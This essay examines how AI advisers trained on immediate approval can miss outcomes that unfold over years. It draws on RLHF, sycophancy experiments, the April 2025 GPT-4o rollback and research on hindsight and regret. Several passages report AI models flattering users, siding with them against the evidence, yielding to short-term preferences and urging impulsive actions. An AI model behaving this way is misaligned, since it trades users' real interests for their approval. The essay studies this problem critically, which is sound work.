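# How AI advisers can learn what people value in outcomes that take years

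## Why ordinary feedback misses outcomes that take years

People use AI systems as advisers on personal decisions, such as whether to change careers, end a relationship, return to college or agree to an operation. Developers train these systems mainly on judgements that people give within minutes of reading an answer, but the results of a decision may take years to appear. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on what people want and value, do not yet know whether an adviser can learn from those late results or from a substitute for them.

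A 34-year-old nurse, for example, might ask an AI assistant whether to retrain as a teacher because, after twelve years on hospital wards, the night shifts are wearing her down. Retraining would take a year, and she would lose most of a year's pay. She will not know whether it was a good move until she has taught for a while, perhaps at 39. By then she will be judging her evenings, her savings, her marriage and the kind of person she has become, as well as the job. This is a life-scale outcome, a result of a decision that unfolds over years and that a person judges as part of a whole life.

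Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The career share comes to nearly 10,000 conversations, or about one in 65 of the filtered sample. In 2025, Anthropic had noticed that people seeking interpersonal advice were often at a transitional moment, such as working out their next career move.

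Other counts differ, largely because researchers use different denominators. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages to ChatGPT, which about 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work, and "practical guidance" was among the three most common topics, though that label also includes many how-to questions. According to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection.

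Counting people instead of messages raises the share, since someone who asks one such question among hundreds of messages still counts. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that about half of US adults use chatbots. Together, these figures would imply that at most one in ten US adults regularly asks chatbots for personal advice. A May 2026 survey found a similar share. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of US adults online used AI for some social, emotional or personal purpose (including entertainment), and 38% of those, or about 10% of adults online, had asked for advice on personal matters in the previous six months.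 Of the same 27%, 39% had at some point used AI to think about their career or education.

Many people act on a chatbot's advice. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 UK residents each talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 64.8% of those who had discussed careers reported following its advice.

### How an assistant learns from comparisons

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe for training an assistant on feedback, which has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and use these picks to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. Finally, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the assistant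 towards the answers that score high. A feedback episode is any occasion on which someone's reaction is recorded for training.

Suppose the assistant writes two replies to the nurse. Reply A tells her that twelve years of explaining things to frightened patients will serve her well in a classroom, and lays out the routes into teaching. Reply B asks what exactly she wants to get away from, and suggests a week's observation in a school before she gives notice. Each reply has a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choices between pairs, connects the scores to the pick:

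P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The probability that a judge prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)), where e is about 2.72. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%, and if A leads by two, it is 88%.

Developers know which answers the judges picked but not the scores behind those picks, so they fit the reward model by looking for scores that would have made the picks probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the judge chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88%, and about 2.1 if it was 12%. Training shifts the scores to reduce these penalties.

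The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a high score means that an answer is likely to beat other answers, not that it is good advice. If both replies would lead the nurse into a job she hates, the judge still has to pick one. The scores also reflect whatever criteria the judge used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical text on deep learning, states that the reward represents the aspects of the answer that the judge relied on, within the range of examples in the data, and that the comparisons don't fully determine the reward beyond that range. If judges relied on warmth and clarity, the reward model measures warmth and clarity. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", where a proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that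 matters.

The formula does not include time, so it works the same way whether a judge compares the two replies after five minutes or after five years. The problem is which comparisons developers can collect.

At the end of the chat, the nurse can judge whether the reply answered her question, whether she understood it, and whether it took account of the mortgage she mentioned. With a little effort she can also check the entry requirements and the starting salary. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should optimise models for long-term wellbeing, but they accept that preference training works well where success shows at once, as it does here. But the nurse can't tell whether she will finish the course, whether she will like a room of thirty teenagers as much in her fourth year as in her first week, or how her life would have gone if she had stayed on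 the ward. If she approves of the reply, she gives immediate approval, a favourable judgement made before anyone knows the consequences. Such approval may also reward sycophancy, which is agreement or validation that the evidence does not justify. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for training that concentrates on immediate approval. Such training assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.

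The judge may be the nurse, a paid rater, an expert or another AI model. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had one copy of Claude grade pairs of responses against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. For mathematics and code, developers can often use an automatic check of the answer instead of a preference, but nobody can write such a check for a question like "Should I become a teacher?"

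A better judge helps. A careers counsellor with twenty years' experience will mark down a reply that ignores the loss of pay, drawing on what earlier clients learned from bad experiences. Ordinary feedback therefore contains forecasts about the long run, but it has no step that corrects a wrong forecast using what later happens in the nurse's life. If most counsellors confidently make the same mistake, their scores will reflect it.

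### Four obstacles to learning from the result

Asking the person later, the obvious remedy, is harder than it sounds, for reasons psychologists identified long ago in human learners. In a 1986 paper on rational choice, Tversky and Kahneman disputed the claim that experience teaches people to decide well. They argued that learning needs accurate and immediate feedback, which managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often lack. Outcomes come late, are hard to attribute to one action, and are partly due to chance. People don't learn what the other decision would have led to, and the most important decisions come only once. This list includes three of the obstacles an AI adviser faces (delay, attribution and rarity) but omits change in the person who evaluates the outcome.

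The plainest problem is delay. If the nurse's answer takes five years, a developer who learns only from such answers gets two rounds of correction in a decade, and by then the assistant she spoke to is long out of service. The technology is also too new to have a long-term record. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so as of December 2026 nobody has lived for five years with a decision they talked over with it. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 71% of those who used AI for social or personal purposes agreed that it gives them good advice, but 82% of the same group had been using AI for two years or less. They may be right, but most of them cannot yet know whether its advice about careers was good.

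Waiting years for feedback would solve only the problem of delay, not that of attribution. Suppose the nurse reports at 39 that she is happy. In five years she has also had a child, moved to a cheaper town, gained a head teacher she admires and stopped working nights, so it is hard to tell how much of her happiness comes from teaching. It is also hard to tell whether the advice affected her decision, because she may have made up her mind before she opened the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead, and 22% of the people in its sample mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals.

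In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions earned a late reward is called the credit assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues point out that, in practice, feedback gets sparse and noisy as the wait grows, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. For an assistant, that signal is people's reactions during the conversation. This drift can happen without any developer choosing short-term approval over long-term benefit.

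Such decisions are also rare. The nurse retrains once or not at all, so she never gets to compare the two outcomes. She could compare Reply A with Reply B because both were on the screen, but at 39 she can report only on the life she has lived. She may be happy teaching, but she has no way to find out whether she would have been happier as a ward manager.

An AI adviser has one advantage over a nurse deciding whether to retrain. She decides once, but the adviser may answer thousands of nurses, some of whom retrain while others stay, and it could learn from their pooled reports. Those reports would still not show how each nurse would have fared had she chosen differently. Nurses who leave probably differ from those who stay. They may be more restless, have more savings, or work in worse hospitals. A plain comparison of the two groups would mix up those differences with the effect of the move.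 Someone would have to compare leavers and stayers who were alike at the start, and even then an important difference that went unrecorded could distort the result.

The last obstacle, change in the evaluator, would remain even if a machine could show the nurse both of her possible lives in full. At 34 she cares about regular hours and a secure income. After five years in schools, she may care far more about her pupils and no longer mind the pay. If she had stayed in nursing, she might instead take pride in running a ward and find the idea of teaching faintly embarrassing. Some of the change is only new information, such as how tiring classrooms are, but part of it is a change in what she counts as a good result. Philosophers call the extreme case a transformative experience, one that teaches people what they could not have known beforehand and changes what they value.

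The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this disagreement because it gives each reply a single score. If the woman of 34 prefers Reply B and the woman of 39 prefers Reply A, and both picks go into the data with equal weight, the best fit gives the two replies the same score. The reward model then treats them as equally good, which neither woman believes. A developer could instead keep only the earlier pick or only the later one, but would then have to decide whose standard should govern, and collecting more comparisons would not settle that.

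### Late results and life-scale results

Many outcomes arrive after the conversation without raising all of these problems. Suppose the nurse asks for shoes she can stand in all day, likes the recommendation, and has blisters by the following Thursday. Her second rating corrects her first, because the shoes caused the blisters, she can buy another pair and compare, and neither her feet nor her wishes have changed in a week. The only obstacle to getting accurate feedback was the delay, and a short message the next weekend would solve that.

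An outcome can take years and still be merely delayed rather than life-scale. A savings bond that matures in ten years pays out late, but the saver can read the sum off a statement and compare it with what other bonds on sale the same day would have paid. A life-scale outcome also brings the other obstacles, usually all at once. Writers who want longer-term training do not always make this distinction. Anderson and colleagues count as "long-horizon" anything that shows itself over days, weeks or longer, which groups the blisters with the career change.

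Researchers can already measure outcomes that are merely delayed. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a conversation with an AI system straight away. It then looks for a related event, such as a booking confirmation in their email, and prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and reconsidered 71 of the 182 conversations it captured. Their trust ratings shifted, mostly downwards, but with only eight people this is weak evidence.

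The extension also covers careers, through job applications, CVs and interviews. For the nurse, it might pick up the email offering her a place on a teaching course. She could then say whether the assistant had the entry requirements right, but at 34 she could not yet know how the decision would turn out years later.

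## Immediate approval as a measure of good advice

If the nurse gives the assistant's reply a thumbs-up before she closes the chat, that is immediate approval, the kind of evidence developers have most of. People easily confuse it with three other things. Satisfaction is how content she is with the assistant over weeks of use, and she may be satisfied overall while disliking several of its answers. Engagement is her behaviour, such as how long she talks and how often she comes back. Informed endorsement is how she would judge the advice if she knew the relevant facts, including how the decision turned out.

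These measures can conflict. The nurse might come back every night because she is anxious and the advice isn't helping, or never come back because the first answer settled the matter. Companies that recommend videos and posts met this problem years ago when, according to Denton and colleagues, they found that clicks and likes often diverged from users' longer-term interests. They then moved to longer-term measures, mostly retention and continued use, as stand-ins for satisfaction. Optimising for these can overlook or worsen addiction and weakened relationships. Counting how many users return is therefore little better than counting thumbs-ups.

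### The case for approval

A user can rate advice in a second, and a developer can use the rating the same week to compare two versions of a model. Ratings also help reveal obvious failures. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

A deeper argument for asking the nurse what she thinks of the reply is that it at least leaves the verdict with her. If she doesn't decide what counts as good advice for her, a researcher, a company or another model will. A rater who marks down Reply A because it ignores the loss of pay has assumed that pay matters to her. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) hold that each person must discover their own values. An AI system that replaces the user's value judgements with its own, however well-intentioned,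 risks disempowering that user.

Her approval is also close to informed endorsement for the parts of the reply she can check on the spot, such as the entry requirements.

All this supports using her approval as evidence about the parts of a reply that she can judge. But a thumbs-up applies to the whole reply, including the forecast about her life in teaching, and training on it changes the whole reply. Respecting her judgement also doesn't settle when to ask for it, because she would still be the judge if someone asked her again at 39.

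### How training breaks the link

When an assistant is only partly trained, the replies that judges approve of usually give good advice, because judges reject replies that get the facts wrong or ignore the question. Later in training, approval and good advice can diverge, as in this invented example. Suppose judges' approval of a reply is the sum of its accuracy and its flattery. Flattery harms the nurse because praise takes the place of a warning she needed, so suppose a reply's value to her is its accuracy minus half its flattery.

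| Reply | Accuracy | Flattery | Approval | Worth to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training, A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Early in training, B | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Early in training, C | 9 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Late in training, D | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Late in training, E | 9 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Late in training, F | 9 | 8 | 17 | 5 |

Early in training, approval ranks the replies correctly, and the assistant moves from replies like A, worth 0.5, to replies like C, worth 7. By then the assistant is about as accurate as it can be, so its replies differ mainly in flattery, and the judges, applying the same standard as before, pick the more flattering ones. As training moves the assistant from replies like E to replies like F, approval rises from 13 to 17 while worth falls from 7 to 5. D, the best reply in the table, loses both of its comparisons.

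This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target. Targeting approval doesn't always do serious damage. A developer who stopped at reply C would have gained a great deal from approval, and judges who noticed flattery and marked it down would have chosen D. The damage also depends on how soon accuracy reaches its limit. In programming there is usually a better answer to find, and a test can confirm it. In the nurse's case, nobody knows how she will feel about teaching in her fourth year, so replies soon become as accurate as they can be on that point, and any further gain in approval has to come from something other than accuracy.

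The clearest measured example of favourable ratings going with worse later results comes from teaching. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), the economists Scott Carrell and James West studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigned students at random to professors in compulsory courses such as introductory calculus, so popular professors could not attract the stronger students. Everyone in a course followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. Students also had to take the more advanced courses that followed, so Carrell and West could track how each professor's students did later.

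Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better student evaluations, but their students did worse in the advanced courses. Less experienced professors tended to produce better results in the introductory course, while more experienced professors tended to produce better results afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced professors may have kept closely to the exam material, while the more experienced ones may have taught a broader understanding that helped students later.

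The students' ratings did track how much they were learning for the current exam, but the students could not see what the next course would need. The nurse has a harder judgment to make, because she would have to foresee several years of her life, and no common exam will measure how they go. Carrell and West's result shows that people can give higher ratings to what serves them worse later, even after months to form a view. But the study covered grades at a single academy, so it doesn't show that well-liked life advice generally turns out badly.

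### Approval of flattering advice

Researchers have measured something close to the table's example of flattery in AI systems. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts, ranging from general requests for advice to descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models date from the period of GPT-4o, so these rates may not hold for current assistants.

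How often an adviser should agree is also debatable. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues grant that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement. The study compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, so we don't know whether close friends would have sided with the writer as often as the models did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that changing the pronouns or tone can also flip the models' verdicts, which leads one researcher, Calacci, to regard the measured rates as closer to a minimum.

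The experiments on people matter more for judging whether approval is a measure of good advice. Cheng and colleagues had 800 US participants each recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic model were 1.04 points more convinced that they were right than those who got the disapproving one, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, and the differences were larger. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got a sycophantic one.

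Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A developer training on those quality ratings would have moved the model towards endorsing users.

Better instructions to raters might not fix this. A warmer, more human style made no significant difference to how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, so learning to discount a friendly tone would not have protected them. Telling them the reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence. Many participants called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", so raters told to choose the more objective answer could easily pick the flattering one.

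The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement, so the benefits of criticism may explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' intentions right after the exchange, but not whether anyone apologised or whether the friendship recovered. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Still, the results show that people gave higher ratings to replies that did not examine their initial view. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Such a reply to the nurse would praise her courage without asking what her husband thinks of living on one salary.

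Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They had a model flag those with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the exchange could distort the user's beliefs, or that the user was handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to the assistant. Users gave a thumbs-up to all three kinds of flagged conversation more often than to conversations in general. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

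Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations with signs that harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had come to hold a false belief without noticing the mistake were rated above average. This is good evidence that approval measures the quality of advice only when users can see the results, which they can't with most career advice on the day they receive it.

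The data can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users also choose whether to rate a reply, and some may want someone else to make a decision for them, which isn't always a mistake.

High ratings for such conversations do not automatically carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and kept the answers that the reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies barely changed, so selecting by the reward model's scores neither favoured such replies, as the raw ratings did, nor filtered them out.

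### The April 2025 rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that its changes had weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the invented example, the company had put more weight on approval and less on whatever had been penalising flattery.

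The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger. Neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small-scale user tests showed a problem, and none of them specifically measured excessive agreeableness. Some experts had expressed concern about the model's style, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. User tests are poorly suited to finding this kind of fault because the fault itself pleases users.

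OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to see how people were using the product. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company as saying that "deeply personal advice" had not been a primary focus.

This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not an experiment. OpenAI released several changes together, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the ratings alone. The episode does show that a well-resourced developer can add approval data in good faith and get a worse adviser within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead.

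### Approval and attachment over weeks of use

Ratings change with longer use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model with a steering vector, an adjustable change to its internal activity, and randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. At one extreme, the model was warm, told jokes, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. At the other, it was cold and formal.

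After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. The warm versions were still ahead after a month, however, so a developer relying on the first ratings would have exaggerated the benefit of warmth but still picked the version people ended up preferring.

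Attachment, however, grew. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and the average rose by about 1.9 points a week, faster with the warm versions, even as they felt less understood. Among all participants, 23% grew more attached to the model while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. A developer who relied on engagement would badly misjudge these people, because they might well keep returning to something they enjoyed less and less.

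After four weeks, participants who used warm versions had about the same emotional and social health as those who used cold ones, although the warm versions had lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation. Participants who discussed personal and emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A four-week trial can't rule out good or bad effects that take years to appear.

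One result suggests that the wording of the question matters. When Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful the model was, instead of how engaging or likeable, participants rated the warm and cold versions equally all month, so they could apparently separate charm from usefulness. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, though, people gave higher quality ratings to replies that took their side. A better question may therefore reduce the effect of a charming manner on ratings without reducing the effect of agreement.

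### Holding on to a stated goal

Users can also push an adviser towards what they want to hear within a single conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a test built from 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. For example, someone might want to train without getting injured but prefer extreme challenges to a gradual build-up. In the longest version, one AI model gave advice while a second played a user who insisted on the immediate preference for ten rounds.

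The odds that the adviser sided with the immediate preference grew by roughly 40% a round, based on the reported coefficient. It also gave way more readily when the simulated user argued from personal experience. In a separate test on open-ended personal questions, however, models were more likely to challenge how a user had framed the problem when given a short profile of that person.

Kelley and Riedl used only one model for the ten-round test, included no real people, and explained in the adviser's instructions why an agreeable answer would be tempting. Each scenario also includes the person's long-term goal, and the adviser is instructed to serve it. The test therefore measures whether a model holds on to a goal it has been given, not whether it can find out what the goal is. Finding out is the hardest part of advising the nurse, because nothing in her chat states what she will care about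 at 39. Even a perfect score on GoalPref-Bench would not show that a model could work that out.

### The alignment myopia argument

Denton and colleagues fit such findings into their broader argument about alignment myopia. The benefits of talking to an AI system, such as relief, confidence or a finished task, come at once and are easy to express in a rating. Many possible harms build up over repeated use and don't appear in any single conversation. Training based on ratings will therefore favour the benefits and miss the harms. They trace this through four areas of wellbeing (thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency). In one year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise.

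The first half of the argument is well supported. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering advice more highly, and the April 2025 update suggests that giving ratings extra weight can make a deployed model more sycophantic. The evidence linking training to lasting harm is much weaker. Denton and colleagues review existing research without testing the link themselves, and some of that research suggests the opposite, for instance that people who already have a moderate social network can gain in long-term wellbeing from AI companions.

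They also say that the behaviours this training encourages can enable the harms they list or make them worse, but are not the only cause. This qualification matters more for some harms than for others. Developers can train sycophancy into a model or out of it. But a specialist may lose skill simply because the software does the work well, even if it never flatters anyone. Changing the feedback would help reduce sycophancy but might do little to prevent this loss of skill.

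Denton and colleagues want developers to work out where short-term and long-term aims conflict and how to balance them. They do not propose discarding immediate preferences or replacing them with one fixed idea of what is good for people, which would bring back the question of who decides for the nurse. The practical difficulty, they say, is that evidence of long-term effects mostly arrives after developers have built the model and seldom influences its training.

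## Whether people judge their past choices well in hindsight

If people overrate advice because they cannot yet see its results, the obvious remedy is to ask them again once they can. This is called hindsight feedback. Suppose the nurse took the teaching course, and at 39 she tells a researcher that it was the right decision. She now knows what it is like to teach, which she did not know when she gave her thumbs-up at 34, but it is less clear what her answer is evidence of.

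She could be reporting how the five years felt from moment to moment (her experienced wellbeing) or how she remembers them, which may be different. She could also mean that the decision was wise given what she knew at 34, or that teaching has become part of who she is and she would not want to be anyone else.

These can all differ in the same person. Suppose the nurse spent four years exhausted and worried about money, then moved to a kinder school and had a good fifth year. Her life felt bad for most of that time, but she remembers it warmly because the good year comes to mind. Her decision was rash, since she gave notice without visiting a school or checking whether she could pay the mortgage. She now thinks of herself as a teacher and can hardly imagine being anything else. If a developer uses her "yes" to score the original advice, the assistant may learn to encourage rash decisions.

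A developer could also avoid the five-year wait by having a model generate the consequences, a method called simulated hindsight. But the person judging those consequences could still mean any of these things.

### Remembering an experience and living through it

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water on two occasions. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then left it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but average discomfort fell from about 8.3 to 5.7 on a dial from 0 to 14.

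The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and then some more, so anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one. Yet 22 of the 32 students chose the long one, and most said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average they correctly judged it to be longer, but they gave its length little weight. Of the 11 students who felt little or no relief at the end, five chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

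Kahneman and colleagues had seen the same pattern before. People tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its last one, which psychologists call the peak-end rule, and they largely neglect its duration. In an earlier experiment, people read someone else's discomfort ratings, supposedly taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. Averaging the worst rating and the last one gives the same order:

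- 2, 5, 8 has a peak-end average of (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 and a total of 15.
- 2, 5, 8, 4 has a peak-end average of (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 and a total of 19.

The second series includes more discomfort in total but leaves a better impression.

Later research supports the basic finding. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. In a 2022 meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues found that the peak-end effect is large and robust, and stronger than the effect of duration.

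The effect is much less certain to carry over to five years of someone's life. The longest episode Kahneman and colleagues describe is a 69-minute colonoscopy, and a teacher is unlikely to overlook four miserable years as easily as a student overlooks 30 seconds of cold water. Kahneman and colleagues accept that duration may count when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expected, and suspect that the first moments sometimes dominate people's judgment. A good ending may also deserve extra weight in a career, because the nurse may value having worked her way to something better. None of the students gave a comparable reason for choosing more pain. Kahneman and colleagues call their choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds.

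In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher John Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if a milder ending would make patients judge the whole episode less bad. An adviser trained on remembered wellbeing would face a similar choice whenever one option offered better years and another a better ending. The date of the follow-up would matter too, since the nurse might give one answer in July, after her pupils' exam results, and another in November.

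### Growing to like what cannot be undone

People may also change how they feel about a choice because they have to live with it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs. Each student printed two of their own pictures and gave one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Over those days, students who could not swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, than students who could. The difference remained about six days after the chance to swap had expired, but it then fell just short of statistical significance. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, did not expect the chance to swap to matter.

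Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment to rule out the possibility that people choose more carefully when they know a choice is final. Students ranked nine art posters, chose either their third or fourth favourite to take home, and only then learned whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange the poster ranked it higher than before, while those who had a month to exchange it did not. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two arrangements to another 89 students, about two thirds preferred the one that allowed exchanges.

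Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people first try to change a disappointing situation, and change how they see it only when they can't. Someone who finds a date boring will date someone else, while someone who finds their spouse boring may decide that dull people are kind.

The evidence that people are less satisfied with decisions they can reverse is reasonably good. In the original experiments, Gilbert and Ebert measured the actual feelings of only 25 people in the first and 29 in the second. But a later review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), concludes that studies have consistently found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions.

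Psychologists have also studied whether choosing changes preferences. For decades, they had people rate some objects, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rose. But if ratings are a little noisy, someone who picks one of two equally rated objects probably liked it slightly more all along, and the higher second rating may only reflect that earlier preference. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had corrected for this bias. They still found a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

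Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) found no such effect in *Does choice change preferences?*, an experiment with real money. People first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse, so the experimenters in effect decided at random whether each person would take the lottery or reject it. Later, people picked that lottery over a new one almost equally often whether they had taken it or rejected it. But the first choice involved no sacrifice, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic say their study does not cover choices with trade-offs. The nurse's choice was nearly all trade-off, so the older experiments are closer to her case. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated chosen holiday destinations more highly three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

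Even if the nurse has come to love teaching because she could not easily go back, her contentment is real. But she might have come to love running a ward for the same reason, so her contentment is weak evidence that teaching was the better choice. Reported wellbeing may also drift back towards its earlier level after a change, a process called adaptation, which would make the two paths look even more alike.

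If final choices leave people more satisfied, training on later satisfaction could favour advice that the nurse resign first and make the best of it. Reply B instead kept her options open by suggesting a week in a school before she gave notice. Gilbert and Ebert themselves note that being able to change course is valuable when people know little about a job or partner beforehand and could make a dreadful mistake. An adviser who raises more options may also give people more to regret. Kirkebøen, a researcher quoted by Science Norway, says people tend to be happier with a bottle of wine picked from three than with the same bottle picked from a hundred.

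### Regret over acting and not acting

Asking about regret seems to avoid this problem because regret concerns the decision itself, but what people regret may depend on how long ago they decided. In 1994, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed that people's recent regrets centre on things they did, and their long-term regrets on things they failed to do. They asked 32 adults in Ithaca, New York, to think of the action and the inaction they most regretted from the past week and from their whole lives. For the past week, 53% regretted the action more, while for their whole lives, 84% regretted the inaction more.

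The long-term result has not held up well. In *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, Richardson and Gilovich (2023) analysed answers from 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. The visitors wrote down both kinds of regret and hung a card under the one that troubled them more.

| Study | Time span | Regretted the action more | Regretted the inaction more |
|---|---|---|---|
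| Ithaca, 32 people | Past week | 53% | 47% |
| Ithaca, 32 people | Whole life | 16% | 84% |
| Chicago, 2,600 people | Last few days | 58% | 42% |
| Chicago, 2,600 people | Life so far | 51% | 49% |

In Chicago, people did regret inactions more over the longer span, but the shift was small and inactions never became the more common regret. Richardson and Gilovich call this a partial replication. They suggest that many visitors to a family museum were too young to have long-standing regrets, which is plausible but untested.

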